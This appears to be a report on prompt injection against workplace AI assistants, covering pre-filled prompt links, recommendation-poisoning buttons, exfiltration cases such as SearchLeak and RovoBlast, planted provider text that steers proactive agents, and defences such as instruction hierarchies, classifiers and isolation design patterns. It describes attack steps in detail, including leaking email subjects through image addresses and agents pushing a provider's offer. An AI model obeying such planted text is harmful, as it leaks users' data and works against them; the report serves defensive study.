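**These features probably make an assistant read strangers' text more often.** This is an inference from the fact that clicking a button takes less effort than typing a request, so someone who would have skimmed a ticket may click instead. Companies design suggestions to encourage use. *IceBreaker for Conversational Agents* (2026), for example, presents a system that writes personalized opening questions so that people will start a conversation. But we can't infer much from that goal about how many more tickets a support team would summarize because of a button.

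**They hide what the product included.** A button labelled "Summarize ticket" doesn't show whether the summary will draw on internal notes or on similar tickets from other customers. In EchoLeak, Copilot's answer left out the email that had shaped it, and most of the website chatbots that Kaya and colleagues studied kept retrieved text out of the owner's logs. This evidence is indirect, because neither example involved a suggested prompt. Buttons probably have the same problem, perhaps to a greater degree, since a person who didn't write the request has less idea of what it covers.

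**They make the request predictable.** In EchoLeak, the researchers had to write an email that covered many topics in order to match questions they couldn't see. An attacker who targets a summary button doesn't have to guess, because the request is the same every time and the open ticket will be part of the context. Anyone who can get an account on the same product can also rehearse the attack before sending it. That this predictability helps attackers is also an inference, since no one in these cases measured whether attacks on a fixed request succeed more often.

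Predictability can also help the defender. Summarizing a ticket doesn't require sending messages or searching other tickets, so developers can switch off those tools for a summary button. This is harder with an open chat box, where the next request might need any of them.

### Requests that arrive in a link

Many assistants accept links that contain a request. When the user clicks one, the assistant opens with the request already in the chat box. This is handy for sharing a prompt with a colleague. But the person who made the link wrote the request, and the assistant receives it as if the user had typed it.

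Pre-filled links undermine a defence that works at least partly against indirect injection. Developers can label a retrieved email as data and train the model to give it less weight than the user's request. But when a link fills in the prompt, the product labels a stranger's words as the user's, so the model gives them the weight of a user request.

Businesses were the first to use pre-filled links this way on a noticeable scale. In February 2026, Microsoft's *That helpful “Summarize with AI” button?* reported on websites with buttons for summarizing an article. These buttons look like suggested prompts, but they belong to the website, not to the assistant. Each one opens the visitor's own assistant with a pre-filled prompt. The prompt contains the request for a summary and an instruction the visitor didn't ask for, to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future.

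Some assistants save facts and preferences from one conversation for use in later ones. If the instruction gets into this memory, it can influence answers weeks later, when the user has forgotten the button. Microsoft calls the practice AI recommendation poisoning. Over 60 days of reviewing links in email traffic, its researchers found more than 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health and finance. All the companies were real businesses, and one was a security vendor. Free tools for making the buttons were easy to find and were marketed as a way to get cited by AI.

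The figures count attempts, not how many people clicked or how many assistants stored the instruction, and Microsoft notes that the effect varied between assistants and over time. Because the researchers looked at links in emails, the count also doesn't measure how common the buttons are across the web. The figures do show that ordinary companies will write instructions for other people's assistants when it is easy and might bring in business.

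Microsoft adds that an assistant that has learned to trust a website may also trust comments that strangers post there. A marketing department that only wanted more citations could therefore cause the assistant to give extra weight to an attacker's comment.

#### SearchLeak

Security researchers have shown that the same kind of link can steal data. *Reprompt*, by the security company Varonis, described a one-click attack on the consumer version of Copilot, and Microsoft patched the flaw in January 2026. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) then showed that a similar attack worked on the search page of Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise, which can look through a company's emails, meetings and files.

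The attacker sends the victim a link to the search page. The link contains text that should be a search query, but Copilot treats it as instructions and follows them as soon as the page opens. Copilot searches the victim's mailbox with the victim's permissions and writes the subject line of an email into the address of an image. The browser requests the image from Bing, Microsoft's search engine, and Bing's servers contact the attacker's server to fetch it. A subject line can be enough to do serious harm, because some services put login codes there.

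The link led to a genuine Microsoft address, so tools that block suspicious websites were unlikely to stop it, and employees who checked the address before clicking had little reason to avoid it. For years the usual advice was to look for a familiar domain, but a familiar domain doesn't show that these links are safe. Microsoft now advises people to be as cautious with links to AI assistants as with downloaded programs.

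Microsoft fixed the flaw, CVE-2026-42824, before it became public in June 2026. Sources disagree about how severe it was:

- Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) labels the flaw "Critical" on the company's own scale but gives it only 6.5 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard scoring system, where 6.5 counts as medium.
- Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026) reports that the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5, which counts as high.
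- The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* disputes this and says that the database's entry also shows 6.5.

The change log in *CVE-2026-42824* (2026), a page on a site that tracks software flaws, explains most of the disagreement over the score. Microsoft's score was added on 4 June and a second assessment on 8 June. They differ only on whether the attack needs the victim to do something. Microsoft judged that it does, which is why its score is 6.5 rather than the second assessment's 7.5. The page lists both scores, so The Next Web may have seen only Microsoft's.

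Microsoft is right on that question, because Taler's attack required a click. But the score treats all user interaction alike. Office workers click links to trusted sites all day, and getting someone to do so is much easier than persuading them to install a program. The dispute is over how to score the flaw, not what the attack could do. Microsoft recorded no exploitation of the flaw.

#### RovoBlast

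Atlassian's assistant, Rovo, had a similar flaw. Rovo searches Jira, Confluence (Atlassian's software for shared documents) and any outside services a company connects. It can connect to more than 50 platforms, including Slack, Google Workspace and Microsoft 365. Varonis' *RovoBlast* (August 2026) explains how a link could put a request into Rovo's chat and run it with the victim's access. Rovo would collect internal data, and its built-in research agent, which browses the web by itself, could send the data to an outside site.

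The link didn't have to specify the victim's company, because Atlassian filled in the default organization. Rovo showed no warning or confirmation prompt and did not mark the conversation as started from a link. Mascellino (2026) points out in *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant* that the activity would have looked like ordinary research in the company's logs.

*One-Click Data Exfiltration via rovoChatPrompt URL Parameter*, by a researcher with the username loacker, describes a flaw in Atlassian's Rovo, which treated the text in a link as a genuine query from the user. In loacker's demonstration, Rovo leaked a private key from a Confluence page. Atlassian received the report on 4 November 2025, paid a $6,000 reward in January and deployed the fix on 8 July 2026. Links of this kind no longer insert a request and run it automatically.

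### Agents that act without a request

Some newer assistants are proactive agents, which watch for opportunities to help and then suggest a product or offer to take the next step without being asked. The user doesn't choose the content or the timing, so an outside company can influence these suggestions through text the agent reads.

*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in October 2026. The attacker is a provider, such as a company with something to sell, that controls only the text attached to its own offer. It can't see the user's data or change the facts about the offer, but it knows that the agent has access to the user's preferences and history. The planted text can therefore tell the agent to keep the offer in focus, find reasons in the user's circumstances for choosing it, and offer help with the next steps.

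The researchers built 144 test cases in which an agent could recommend one of three options, and ran them in three simulated environments. OpenAI's GPT-5 acted as the agent, and six language models took turns playing the user. They mainly measured how often the simulated user explicitly chose the provider's option.

| Environment | Chosen with neutral text | Chosen with planted instructions | Gain in percentage points |
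|---|---|---|---|
| PARE | 9.5% | 86.9% | 77.4 |
| TGL | 15.9% | 62.8% | 47.0 |
| ProPerSim | 27.0% | 60.6% | 33.7 |

These are averages over the six simulated users, with gains calculated from unrounded figures. The choice of option rose in all 18 combinations of environment and user.

Personal reasons made the biggest difference. In PARE, with GPT-5 also playing the user, an instruction to focus on the offer raised its share from 11.8% to 43.8%. Adding an instruction to connect the offer to the user's needs raised it to 79.9%. Offers of further help did not help without those personal reasons, and lowered the share to 34.0% when combined with the first instruction alone. Wang and colleagues also replayed some of the proposals with the wrong product configuration, and the simulated users rejected every one, however long the pitch was.

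In a smaller test, the agent and the user could have up to five exchanges about requests such as taking on an unpaid duty or making a recurring commitment. With planted text, full acceptance rose from two of the 25 tasks (8%) to six (24%), and the agent more often kept pushing the provider's goal after the user had resisted.

The size of these effects is weak evidence about real customers. Wang and colleagues warn that their users were simulated, and language models may be easier to persuade than people spending their own money. Every option also met the user's core requirements, so the study didn't test whether planted text could lead users to choose something unsuitable. The researchers studied what happens once an agent follows planted text, but didn't test defences that might stop it from doing so. The result still matters for permissions because the attack didn't need any forbidden access.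 The provider benefited from the user's private data even though the data never left the agent.

### How small risks add up

An invented example shows why the number of exposures matters. Suppose a company's 2,000 employees each make 10 requests a day to an assistant, and an attacker has planted instructions in a ticket that all of them can search. If the assistant retrieves the ticket for 0.5% of requests, and the instructions succeed 1% of the time when the model reads them, the attack succeeds about once a day on average.

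The employees make 20,000 requests a day, so the model reads the ticket 100 times. If *p* is the chance of success each time and *n* is the number of times, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* = 1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63, or 63%.

Now suppose the assistant reads a ticket only when someone chooses to include it, and two people do so that day. The chance that the planted text fools the model at least once falls to 1 − 0.99^2, or about 2%. The model is just as easy to fool, but it reads the planted text 50 times less often.

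A better model would also help. If it cut the attack's success rate from 1% to 0.1%, the chance of at least one success in a day with 100 exposures would be about 9.5%. Over 20 working days, that chance would still reach 86%, because the assistant keeps retrieving the ticket.

The calculation assumes that the exposures are independent, which is not quite realistic. All 100 requests involve the same planted text and the same model, so instructions that fail once are likely to fail again. In the extreme case, the text has a 1% chance of always working and a 99% chance of never working. The chance of at least one success is then only 1%, whether the model reads the ticket twice or 100 times.

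But in that case a success would affect all 100 requests at once. Whether or not the results are independent, the average number of successes is one a day with automatic retrieval and one every 50 days with two deliberate choices. Real products probably fall between the two cases, since the questions and surrounding documents differ between requests. An attacker can also make the results less dependent on one another by planting several differently worded tickets.

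### Fewer items, a visible list and a keypress

By default, a summary button could read only the ticket on the screen, and the worker could add similar tickets one at a time. An unopened email would then stay out of the context, which would have stopped EchoLeak as its finders described it. However, the assistant would be less useful to the many people who use it to find things they don't remember. A less strict version would still search internal documents but leave out messages from outside the company. Reddy and Gujral write that Microsoft reportedly added similar options after EchoLeak, and acknowledge that Copilot could miss relevant information as a result.

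This remedy doesn't help when the open item contains the attack. In Permiso's tests, the user asked for a summary of the malicious email, and in the GitLab Duo theft, the victim was asking about the attacker's merge request. The remedy also doesn't limit what the model looks up afterwards. A product that starts with one ticket but lets the model search all the others has only moved the automatic retrieval to a later step.

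Each answer could come with a list of every item the model read, showing who wrote each one and marking those from outside the company. The software that assembles the context should produce this list rather than the model, because Copilot followed EchoLeak's instructions to leave the email out of its answer. To reveal hidden text, the list should also let the user see the exact text the model received.

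A list that appears with the answer can help someone notice that a stranger's email shaped a summary, but if the answer contains an image that leaks data, the browser may already have loaded it. To prevent theft, the product would have to show the list before it sends the request, and few people would want to approve 30 documents for every question. It would be more practical to ask only when the context combines outside text with confidential material, since a scope violation needs both. Even then, people who are asked many times a day will start approving without reading.

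**A link can fill in the chat box, but the prompt should run only after the user presses Enter.** Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) shows the risk of skipping this step, using a flaw in the consumer version of Copilot that Microsoft patched in August 2026. A normal link only filled in the request and waited for the user. The attack depended on an undocumented setting that made the request run as soon as the page loaded. Copilot could then read the victim's connected email account and send its contents out, even if the victim closed the tab immediately.

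Requiring the user to press Enter before a pre-filled prompt runs adds almost no effort, since the user was about to read the answer anyway. It would have interrupted SearchLeak and RovoBlast at the first step, and Atlassian's fix for Rovo removed the automatic run. It is weaker against recommendation poisoning, because someone who has just clicked "Summarize with AI" expects a request for a summary and may press Enter without reading to the end of the prompt, where the instruction about memory is.

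The product can help users understand what their keypress will submit by showing the whole request and labeling it as coming from a link, a label Varonis found missing in Rovo. It can also block a linked request from changing the assistant's memory or contacting outside addresses until the user has typed something themselves. The user would still get the summary, but the company behind the button would not get a permanent entry in the assistant's memory.

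## The case for better models and content filters

Reading fewer items and asking for more keypresses would make an assistant safer, but it would also remove some of what people want from it. A manager at the coffee-machine shop might ask why complaints about leaks have gone up this month and what the staff have promised those customers. The developers couldn't have planned for that exact question. To answer it, the assistant has to search hundreds of tickets, read strangers' text in all of them and decide what to look up next.

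People who would enforce the trust boundary in the model start from requests like this one. They argue that if an assistant has to read everything, the model must learn to treat user-generated content as information rather than instructions, and filters should catch much of what it gets wrong.

The best argument for better models and content filters is that the difference between content and instructions often depends on meaning. Suppose a customer writes, "Please send the replacement to my new address," and also asks for other customers' addresses in the same ticket. A worker who requests a summary wants the assistant to report the first sentence, and a worker who requests a draft reply wants the assistant to use it. Neither wants the assistant to obey the request for other customers' addresses. Both requests come from the same customer in the same field, so a rule based on where text came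 from can't separate them, but a model that understands the worker's task might.

Microsoft argues that organizations often need to connect AI systems to their documents for the systems to be useful, and calls the resulting exposure a "fundamental trade-off". OpenAI and Anthropic train their models to resist injections and publish test results. GitLab uses prompts, tags and detection software in Duo. None of these companies relies on the model alone. Microsoft, for instance, adds data governance, requests for the user's consent and fixed rules that block known ways of leaking data.

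### Marking text as data

The simplest technique is a delimiter, a mark that shows where untrusted text starts and ends. The help desk puts one before the ticket and one after it, and uses standing instructions to tell the model that everything in between is a customer's text to summarize. The software also has to remove any copies of the mark from the ticket, or the model could mistake where the customer's text ends.

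In a long ticket, a sentence can be hundreds of words away from the nearest delimiter. Microsoft's Spotlighting technique can mark the whole text. One version replaces every space in the ticket with an unusual character, so "the machine leaks" becomes "the^machine^leaks", and the developers' instructions explain that words joined this way are data. Another version converts the ticket into an encoding such as Base64, which represents any text with 64 ordinary characters. The model has to decode the ticket to summarize it, but the encoded passage looks nothing like an instruction from the developers. Encoding suits only models that can decode long passages without errors.

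According to Microsoft, the technique comes from a March 2024 paper from Microsoft Research. Zarfati (2024) announced it that month alongside Prompt Shields, a filter for applications built on language models, and Microsoft later added it to Prompt Shields as a feature.

Spotlighting may work better than plain delimiters because it changes how all the text looks, and Ye and colleagues found that style influences models more than labels do. But it still relies on the model not following instructions in the marked text.

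### Training models to rank instructions

Developers can also train a model to rank its sources. The model learns to put its maker's rules first, then the instructions of the company that built the product, then the user's request, and to give retrieved content and tool results no authority of their own. This ranking is called an instruction hierarchy. Training usually works as follows:

1. Developers write examples in which instructions from two levels conflict, such as a product rule against discussing refunds and a message that demands one.
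2. The model answers, and a grader checks whether it followed the higher-ranked instruction.
3. The training process rewards answers that did, which makes similar answers more likely.
4. An attacking model searches for conflicts that the trained model still gets wrong, and developers add them to the examples.

For the last step, OpenAI built GPT-Red, a model trained to attack other models, and used the prompt injections it wrote to train GPT-5.6. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it releases so that customers don't get a model with the same attack skills.

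OpenAI has published scores for a small model, GPT-5 Mini, before and after training of this kind. The score rose from 0.84 to 0.95 for conflicts between system and user instructions, and from 0.83 to 0.95 for conflicts between developer and user instructions. It stayed at 0.86 for conflicts between system and developer. Scores on a science exam and a mathematics contest barely changed. However, the model's answers beat those of an older OpenAI model less often (0.66, down from 0.71), and a score for how much people would like its answers fell from 0.46 to 0.40, so the training seems to have made the model slightly less pleasant to use. All of these conflicts are between sources entitled to give instructions, so the results are only indirect evidence of how the model would treat instructions in a customer's comment, which has no such right.

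A ranking helps only if the product puts each piece of text at the right level, and several of the chatbot plugins that Kaya and colleagues studied did not.

### Scanning and cleaning content

A classifier can look for injections before the main model reads anything. It is usually a smaller model that scores each passage from 0 to 1 on how much it resembles an attack. Developers choose a threshold, and the product blocks, removes or flags whatever scores above it. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also more innocent text. Microsoft (2025) describes Prompt Shields as a filter of this kind for instructions hidden in documents, web pages and emails.

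*Detecting Prompt Injection Attacks Against Application Using Classifiers* (Shaheer, Hamid and colleagues, 2025) shows how much a classifier depends on its training examples. The attacks came from a public competition, and an equal number of harmless examples came from passages based on Wikipedia. Words such as "please", "ignore", "respond" and "instructions" were among the most common in the attacks. Wikipedia passages rarely contain such requests, but customers' messages do. A ticket that says "Please ignore my last message and respond by Friday" contains three of those four words.

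Sanitizing cleans text without judging what it means. Before the model reads a page, software removes whatever a human reader couldn't see, such as HTML comments, invisible characters and text in the same colour as the background. This would have removed the hidden comment in the Azure DevOps attack. The software can also normalize the remaining text by replacing unusual forms of a letter with the ordinary one, which makes the text easier to classify. But sanitizing can damage legitimate text, since Persian spelling and some emoji rely on invisible characters, and many projects put guidance for contributors in HTML comments. It also doesn't remove instructions written in visible text.

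### GitLab's guardrails, feature by feature

GitLab publishes a list of the guardrails in Duo, which shows how a real product combines these techniques.

| Duo feature | Guardrail | What carries it out |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Platform | Isolates untrusted content, and detects injection attempts and logs or blocks them | The prompt, plus detection software on GitLab's AI gateway |
| Chat | Keeps answers on topic and discourages role play and malicious instructions | The model, following its prompt |
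| Discussion Summary | Discourages engaging with malicious comments, and warns the user about them without repeating them | The model, following its prompt |
| Code explanation, test generation, refactoring and fixes | Puts the code inside a tag | The model, following its prompt |
| Code Review and Merge Request Summary | Isolates the code | The model, following its prompt |
| Root Cause Analysis | Puts job logs inside a tag and discourages assumptions beyond them | The model, following its prompt |
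| Vulnerability Resolution | Keeps the model to the code change it was given | The model, following its prompt |
| Code suggestions | Scans for passwords and keys | Separate tools such as Gitleaks |

Most of these guardrails are requests to the model. GitLab says its tags "encourage" the model to focus and its prompts "discourage" certain behaviour. Only the detection software and the scan for secrets would still work if an injection had already taken over the model.

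The guardrail for discussion summaries is well thought out, because if Duo quoted a malicious comment in its warning, it could pass on the link the commenter wanted people to click. The entry for code review is too narrow. It mentions only the code, but rogerace's attack on a Duo review came through a comment.

### A layered framework for support chatbots

Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots*, measured how much several defences achieve together. RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means that the chatbot looks up documents before it answers. They built a customer-support chatbot with 500 product documents, three of which it could retrieve passages from at a time, and put three layers around it:

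- An input filter cleans the user's message, compares it with known attack phrases and scores it with a classifier.
- A labelling step marks each piece of context as coming from the system, from retrieval or from the user, tells the model which labels outrank others and scans retrieved passages for known phrases.
- An answer check looks for signs of a successful attack before the user sees the reply.

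They tried 284 attacks on each of three models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Each attack was a single message or document that didn't adapt to the defences, and 100 of them were indirect. An attack succeeded if the chatbot abandoned its assigned role, revealed its standing instructions or produced unsafe content.

| Layers in use | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless questions blocked or altered |
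|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 0% |
| Input filter | 44.2% | 5.1% |
| Labelling and passage scan | 51.8% | 1.3% |
| Answer check | 38.6% | 6.7% |
| Labelling, passage scan and answer check | 22.4% | 7.4% |
| All three | 11.3% | 4.8% |

The three layers together did better than their separate results would predict. If each layer stopped the same share of attacks regardless of what the others removed, the combined rate would be 71.4% × 0.62 × 0.73 × 0.54, or about 17%. The measured rate was 11.3%, so the layers seem to catch different attacks. The input filter, for example, doesn't check retrieved documents. Together, the layers added about 61 milliseconds to each request, too little for a user to notice.

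Some features of the study make the framework look more effective than it is. The answer check blocks replies whose similarity to the chatbot's standing instructions reaches 0.85, and the study used the same threshold to count a leak as successful. For unsafe content, the answer check and the scoring used the same classifier, Llama Guard 2. So for two of the three goals, the answer check was removing the answers that the study would have counted as successes. The study didn't score leaks of another customer's order, which matter more to a help desk.

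The full framework's false alarm rate is also oddly low. It is the share of harmless questions that any layer blocked or altered, and the input filter alone affected 5.1%. Adding layers can't undo those decisions, so the full framework should have affected at least 5.1%, unless the settings changed between tests. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the lower rate to fewer attacks reaching the answer check, but that wouldn't change the results for harmless questions.

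Their ranking places retrieved documents above the user. This makes sense for a shop's public chatbot, where the shop wrote the documents and the user is a stranger. The same order would be wrong for the help desk, where the user is an employee and the documents are tickets written by strangers.

### Developers' own injection tests

Ahmed and colleagues conclude that a stronger model helps only marginally, because GPT-4o resisted attacks only a little better than two much smaller models. All three models are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer results suggest that a stronger model helps more than that.

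Anthropic's *System Card* (1 September 2026) reports several tests of Claude Fable 5.1, a model that can use tools, write code and operate a computer. The broadest test was a benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that runs public competitions in attacking AI models. The benchmark has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks that had worked on several models in those competitions. An attack succeeds if it makes the agent do serious harm, such as leaking private data, deleting files or making a payment. Attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% with 15. With 15 attempts, they succeeded 9.2% of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company, and between 24% and 53% against most others.

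The Claude models had no filters specific to injection in that test, so the gap is good evidence that the choice of model matters. But the attacks were fixed, and Anthropic warns that fixed collections of known attacks can give "a false sense of security". Anthropic's other tests compared results with and without probes, which are filters that inspect tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them.

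| What the attacker targeted | Attempts per scenario | Success without probes | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent, earlier automated attacker | 200 | 9.26% of attempts, 31 of 40 scenarios | 2.05%, 18 of 40 |
| Coding agent, stronger automated attacker | 200 | 56.87%, 38 of 40 | 12.80%, 36 of 40 |
| Agent that operates a computer's screen | 200 | 0.07%, 2 of 14 | 0.07%, 2 of 14 |
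| Agent in a web browser | 10 | 2.64%, 10 of 110 | 0%, 0 of 110 |

An attack counted as successful if the model followed the injected instruction. In the coding and screen tests, the automated attacker had practised on the same scenarios, which Anthropic thinks real attackers could rarely do. The browser attacks were written against an older model and then reused. The browser safeguards also included a classifier that blocks dangerous actions, so not all of the protection came from screening content. Zero successes in 1,100 attempts is an excellent result, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.3%.

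The coding results come from a switch between models. Anthropic runs another filter to stop people from using Fable 5.1 for hacking, and when it flags a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. In the test with the stronger attacker, this happened to about 64% of requests. Every successful attack was on the older model, and none succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered. Those requests may have been easier to defend, so Fable 5.1 is not necessarily immune. Even so, the hacking filter sent most requests to a model that was weaker against the attacks being tested. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

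Injection rates from different months are hard to compare because they depend on the attacker as much as the model. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6. When the model operated a computer through its screen without safeguards, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, rising to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Fable 5.1's rate seven months later was far lower, at 0.07%. But in a coding environment, Opus 4.6 had resisted all 200 attempts, while September's stronger attacker succeeded in nearly every coding scenario.

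OpenAI's figures show a similar gap between kinds of attack. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks in chat succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had trained on GPT-Red's injections. When the instructions arrived through tools and outside content, the average success rate was 3.77% for Sol and between 2.9% and 3.4% for the other two versions, Terra and Luna.

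OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) followed on 7 October. According to 鲍, in *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, the new Sol scored 97.13% for resisting indirect injection and the new Luna 95.80%. If those scores are the share of attacks resisted and the tests were the same as before, Sol did slightly better than its predecessor and Luna slightly worse. OpenAI again used GPT-Red, and a model trained against one attacker should do better against it than against an unfamiliar one.

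Both companies have since introduced newer models, described in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), both published in November.

### False alarms in a help desk

A defence that refuses everything would score perfectly on all of these tests. A usable filter also has to let innocent text through, and user-generated content is full of innocent text that looks like an attack. Customers give the shop instructions, and bug reports list steps to follow. On GitLab, a report about an injection in Duo has to describe the injection, and the security engineers who handle it may want a summary.

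None of the published false-alarm rates covers this kind of text. Ahmed and colleagues measured false alarms on 224 ordinary questions, chosen for words related to customer support. Microsoft says Prompt Shields produces fewer false positives because it considers the context of a prompt, but gives no figure. Anthropic's injection tests don't include a false-alarm rate for the probes. OpenAI checked for unnecessary refusals in its instruction-ranking tests and found little change on one measure (0.91 before training, 0.90 after) and a large improvement on another (0.79 to 1.00).

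Models can raise false alarms too. 鲍 reports that OpenAI has observed its models sometimes mistaking an obstacle in a test for a prompt injection. A help desk assistant making the same kind of mistake might refuse to read out a customer's instructions for returning a machine.

Even a modest false-alarm rate is a burden when attacks are rare. Suppose the shop receives 10,000 tickets a month, of which 10 are attacks, and its filter catches nine of them. If it also flags 4.8% of the harmless tickets, as in the layered framework, that makes about 480 false alarms. Fewer than 2% of the flagged tickets would be attacks, and staff who review them would soon expect the next one to be harmless.

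The harm from a false alarm depends on what the product does with a flag. If it silently drops the ticket from a summary, a real complaint disappears. If it instead declines to summarize the ticket and asks the worker to read it, a false alarm takes a minute or two of the worker's time, so the filter can be much more sensitive, at least for single tickets. To answer the manager's question about hundreds of tickets, someone would have to read all the flagged ones.

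### No guarantee, but a higher price

One objection is that none of these techniques guarantees protection. Microsoft's classifier did not stop EchoLeak, and GitLab says in its own list of guardrails that no system can guarantee complete protection. A conventional permission check returns the same result however many times an attacker tries, whereas a model's small chance of failure adds up over many attempts.

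Supporters of this approach mostly accept the point but reply that security rarely offers guarantees. Layers of defence make attacks less likely to succeed and force attackers to put in more effort. Anthropic notes that its probes inspect inputs and its action classifier inspects outputs, so an attack has to get past both. It adds that real attackers usually don't know the details of the product they are attacking, and that each failed attempt gives someone another chance to notice them.

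In Anthropic's coding tests, the probes cut the stronger attacker's success rate from 57% to 13% of attempts. If every scenario were equally difficult, an attacker would need about eight attempts on average to succeed, instead of two. But the attacker had 200 attempts, and the number of scenarios in which it succeeded at least once only dropped from 38 to 36 out of 40.

How much protection that provides depends on how easily an attacker can try again. An attacker who has to get past a company's email filter and wait for one employee to ask the right question may not get eight tries before someone investigates. In the coffee-machine shop, anyone can make eight attempts in an afternoon by sending eight tickets.

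## The case for keeping untrusted text away from decisions

People who would enforce the trust boundary in a system's design assume that one of those eight tickets will fool the model, and they want to build the product so that this does little harm. To that end, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose that untrusted text must never trigger an action with harmful side effects. The rule covers the model's answers as well as its tools, since an answer can contain a link that leaks data or text that later misleads another model.

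"Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections", published in June 2025, argues that a general-purpose agent with powerful tools is unlikely to offer reliable guarantees. It says better models and detectors may help, but because both rely on language models, the improvements will probably remain rules of thumb that a new attack can break. It compares the problem to image recognition, where more than a decade of research had not stopped altered pictures from fooling classifiers. Models have since become much harder to fool, but the doubt about guarantees still stands, because attackers succeeded in some of Anthropic's tests in September 2026 even with safeguards on.

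Beurer-Kellner and colleagues ask what kinds of agents developers can build today that are both useful and resistant to prompt injection. Each of their six design patterns restricts what an agent can do.

### Six design patterns

#### Action selector

One design has the model translate each request into one of a fixed set of actions, and the result goes to the user without passing back through the model. A customer-service bot might show a link to the customer's last order, open the password settings or open the payment settings. Text in an order record can't steer this bot, because the model never reads the record. The user can still steer it, but only towards another action on the list.

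This suits menus and navigation help. It doesn't suit summaries, because a model has to read a ticket to summarize it.

#### Plan then execute

The model writes a list of tool calls before it reads any untrusted text, and the software then carries out that list. If a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss, the plan is to read the calendar and then email the boss at a fixed address. A calendar invitation from a stranger can't add a step or change the recipient, but it can change what the email says.

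The plan has to fix the tools' arguments as well as their names. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant that commits to using only a search command and a move command to tidy up files. If the text it reads can still affect what it searches for and where it moves the results, an injection could copy private files to a public drive. The pattern suits email and calendar assistants, whose steps rarely depend on a message's content.

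#### Map-reduce

A separate model reads each document and returns a result in a fixed form, such as yes or no. Ordinary code, or another model that sees only those results, then combines them. For example, an agent looking for this month's invoices can ask one isolated model per file whether the file is an invoice. A malicious file can be wrongly included, but it can't affect how the system treats the other files.

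The pattern suits questions about many documents, such as the coffee-machine shop manager's question about leaks. One model per ticket could record whether the customer mentions a leak and classify the staff's promise using a short list such as repair, refund or none. Code would then count the answers. A dishonest customer could still add 50 false answers to the count by sending 50 tickets, but those tickets could also mislead a human who read them all.

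The product-review case in the same paper uses this pattern. A shopper names a category, such as toasters, and an agent summarizes the reviews of each product. If one model reads all the reviews together, one review can contain an instruction to recommend something else. Asking the model to cite a review for each point helps a little, but the shopper has to check the citations, which don't show why the model left a product out.

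With map-reduce, a model reads each review alone and ticks fixed categories such as "good price" or "easy to use", and code adds up the ticks. A malicious review can get every category ticked, but so could ordinary praise. It can't advertise a rival the way reviews did in the simulated water-bottle shop, because no category can include a rival's name. But someone has to choose the categories, and the summary will miss any complaint that fits none of them.

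#### Dual model

The idea of splitting the assistant in two comes from Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. A privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. Ordinary software, which Willison calls the controller, passes material between them. A request to summarize the latest email works like this:

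1. The privileged model asks the controller to fetch the email and store it under a name, such as VAR1.
2. It asks for a summary of VAR1, without seeing what VAR1 contains.
3. The controller gives the email to the quarantined model and stores the summary as VAR2.
4. The privileged model tells the controller to show VAR2 to the user.

The email can corrupt VAR2, but it can't make the privileged model call a tool, because the privileged model only handles the variable's name. Willison allows one exception, which is when the quarantined model has to pick from a fixed set of categories. The controller can then check that the output is one of them before passing it to the privileged model.

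The pattern suits summaries and drafts. It doesn't by itself stop a leak through an image in the answer, since the controller displays whatever VAR2 contains. Willison adds a rule that a model which reads both private data and untrusted text must not produce outside links or images. An attacker could still use plain text to persuade a user to copy something to the attacker's website. Willison called the solution "pretty bad", mainly because it is complicated to build and a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model would undo the protection.

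#### Code then execute

The planning model writes a short program, which can include loops, conditions and calls to quarantined models. This suits requests with several steps, such as finding a document and sending it to everyone who attended a meeting. As in the plan-then-execute pattern, an injection can't add a line to the program, though it can alter the values that pass through it.

#### Context minimization

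The five patterns above protect the model from text it retrieves. Context minimization protects it from text in the user's own request by deleting the request once the model no longer needs it. Suppose a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds instructions to offer a huge discount. The model turns the message into a database query, the software removes the message, and the model then writes the quote from the query's results alone, though the customer can still influence the query. The pattern suits public chatbots that look things up.

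Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply this principle to a furniture shop's chatbot, which answers questions and can file returns or cancel orders. They compare three designs. In the weakest, a classifier judges whether the message as a whole is about furniture, so a customer can get an unrelated request through by adding it to a question about sofas. An action selector, which matches the message to a list of approved requests and runs the closest one, is safer but rejects legitimate requests that aren't on the list. With context minimization, the model writes a reply from the results without seeing the customer's message.

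The furniture case assumes that the chatbot looks up only the shop's own documents and no product reviews, so the main threat is the customer's message, including one that an attacker has tricked the customer into pasting. That assumption is false for many website chatbots, as the study of plugins that scraped reviews showed, and for a help desk that searches old tickets.

### The help desk before and after

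Different requests in the coffee-machine shop call for different patterns.

| Request | Data flow before | Data flow after |
|---|---|---|
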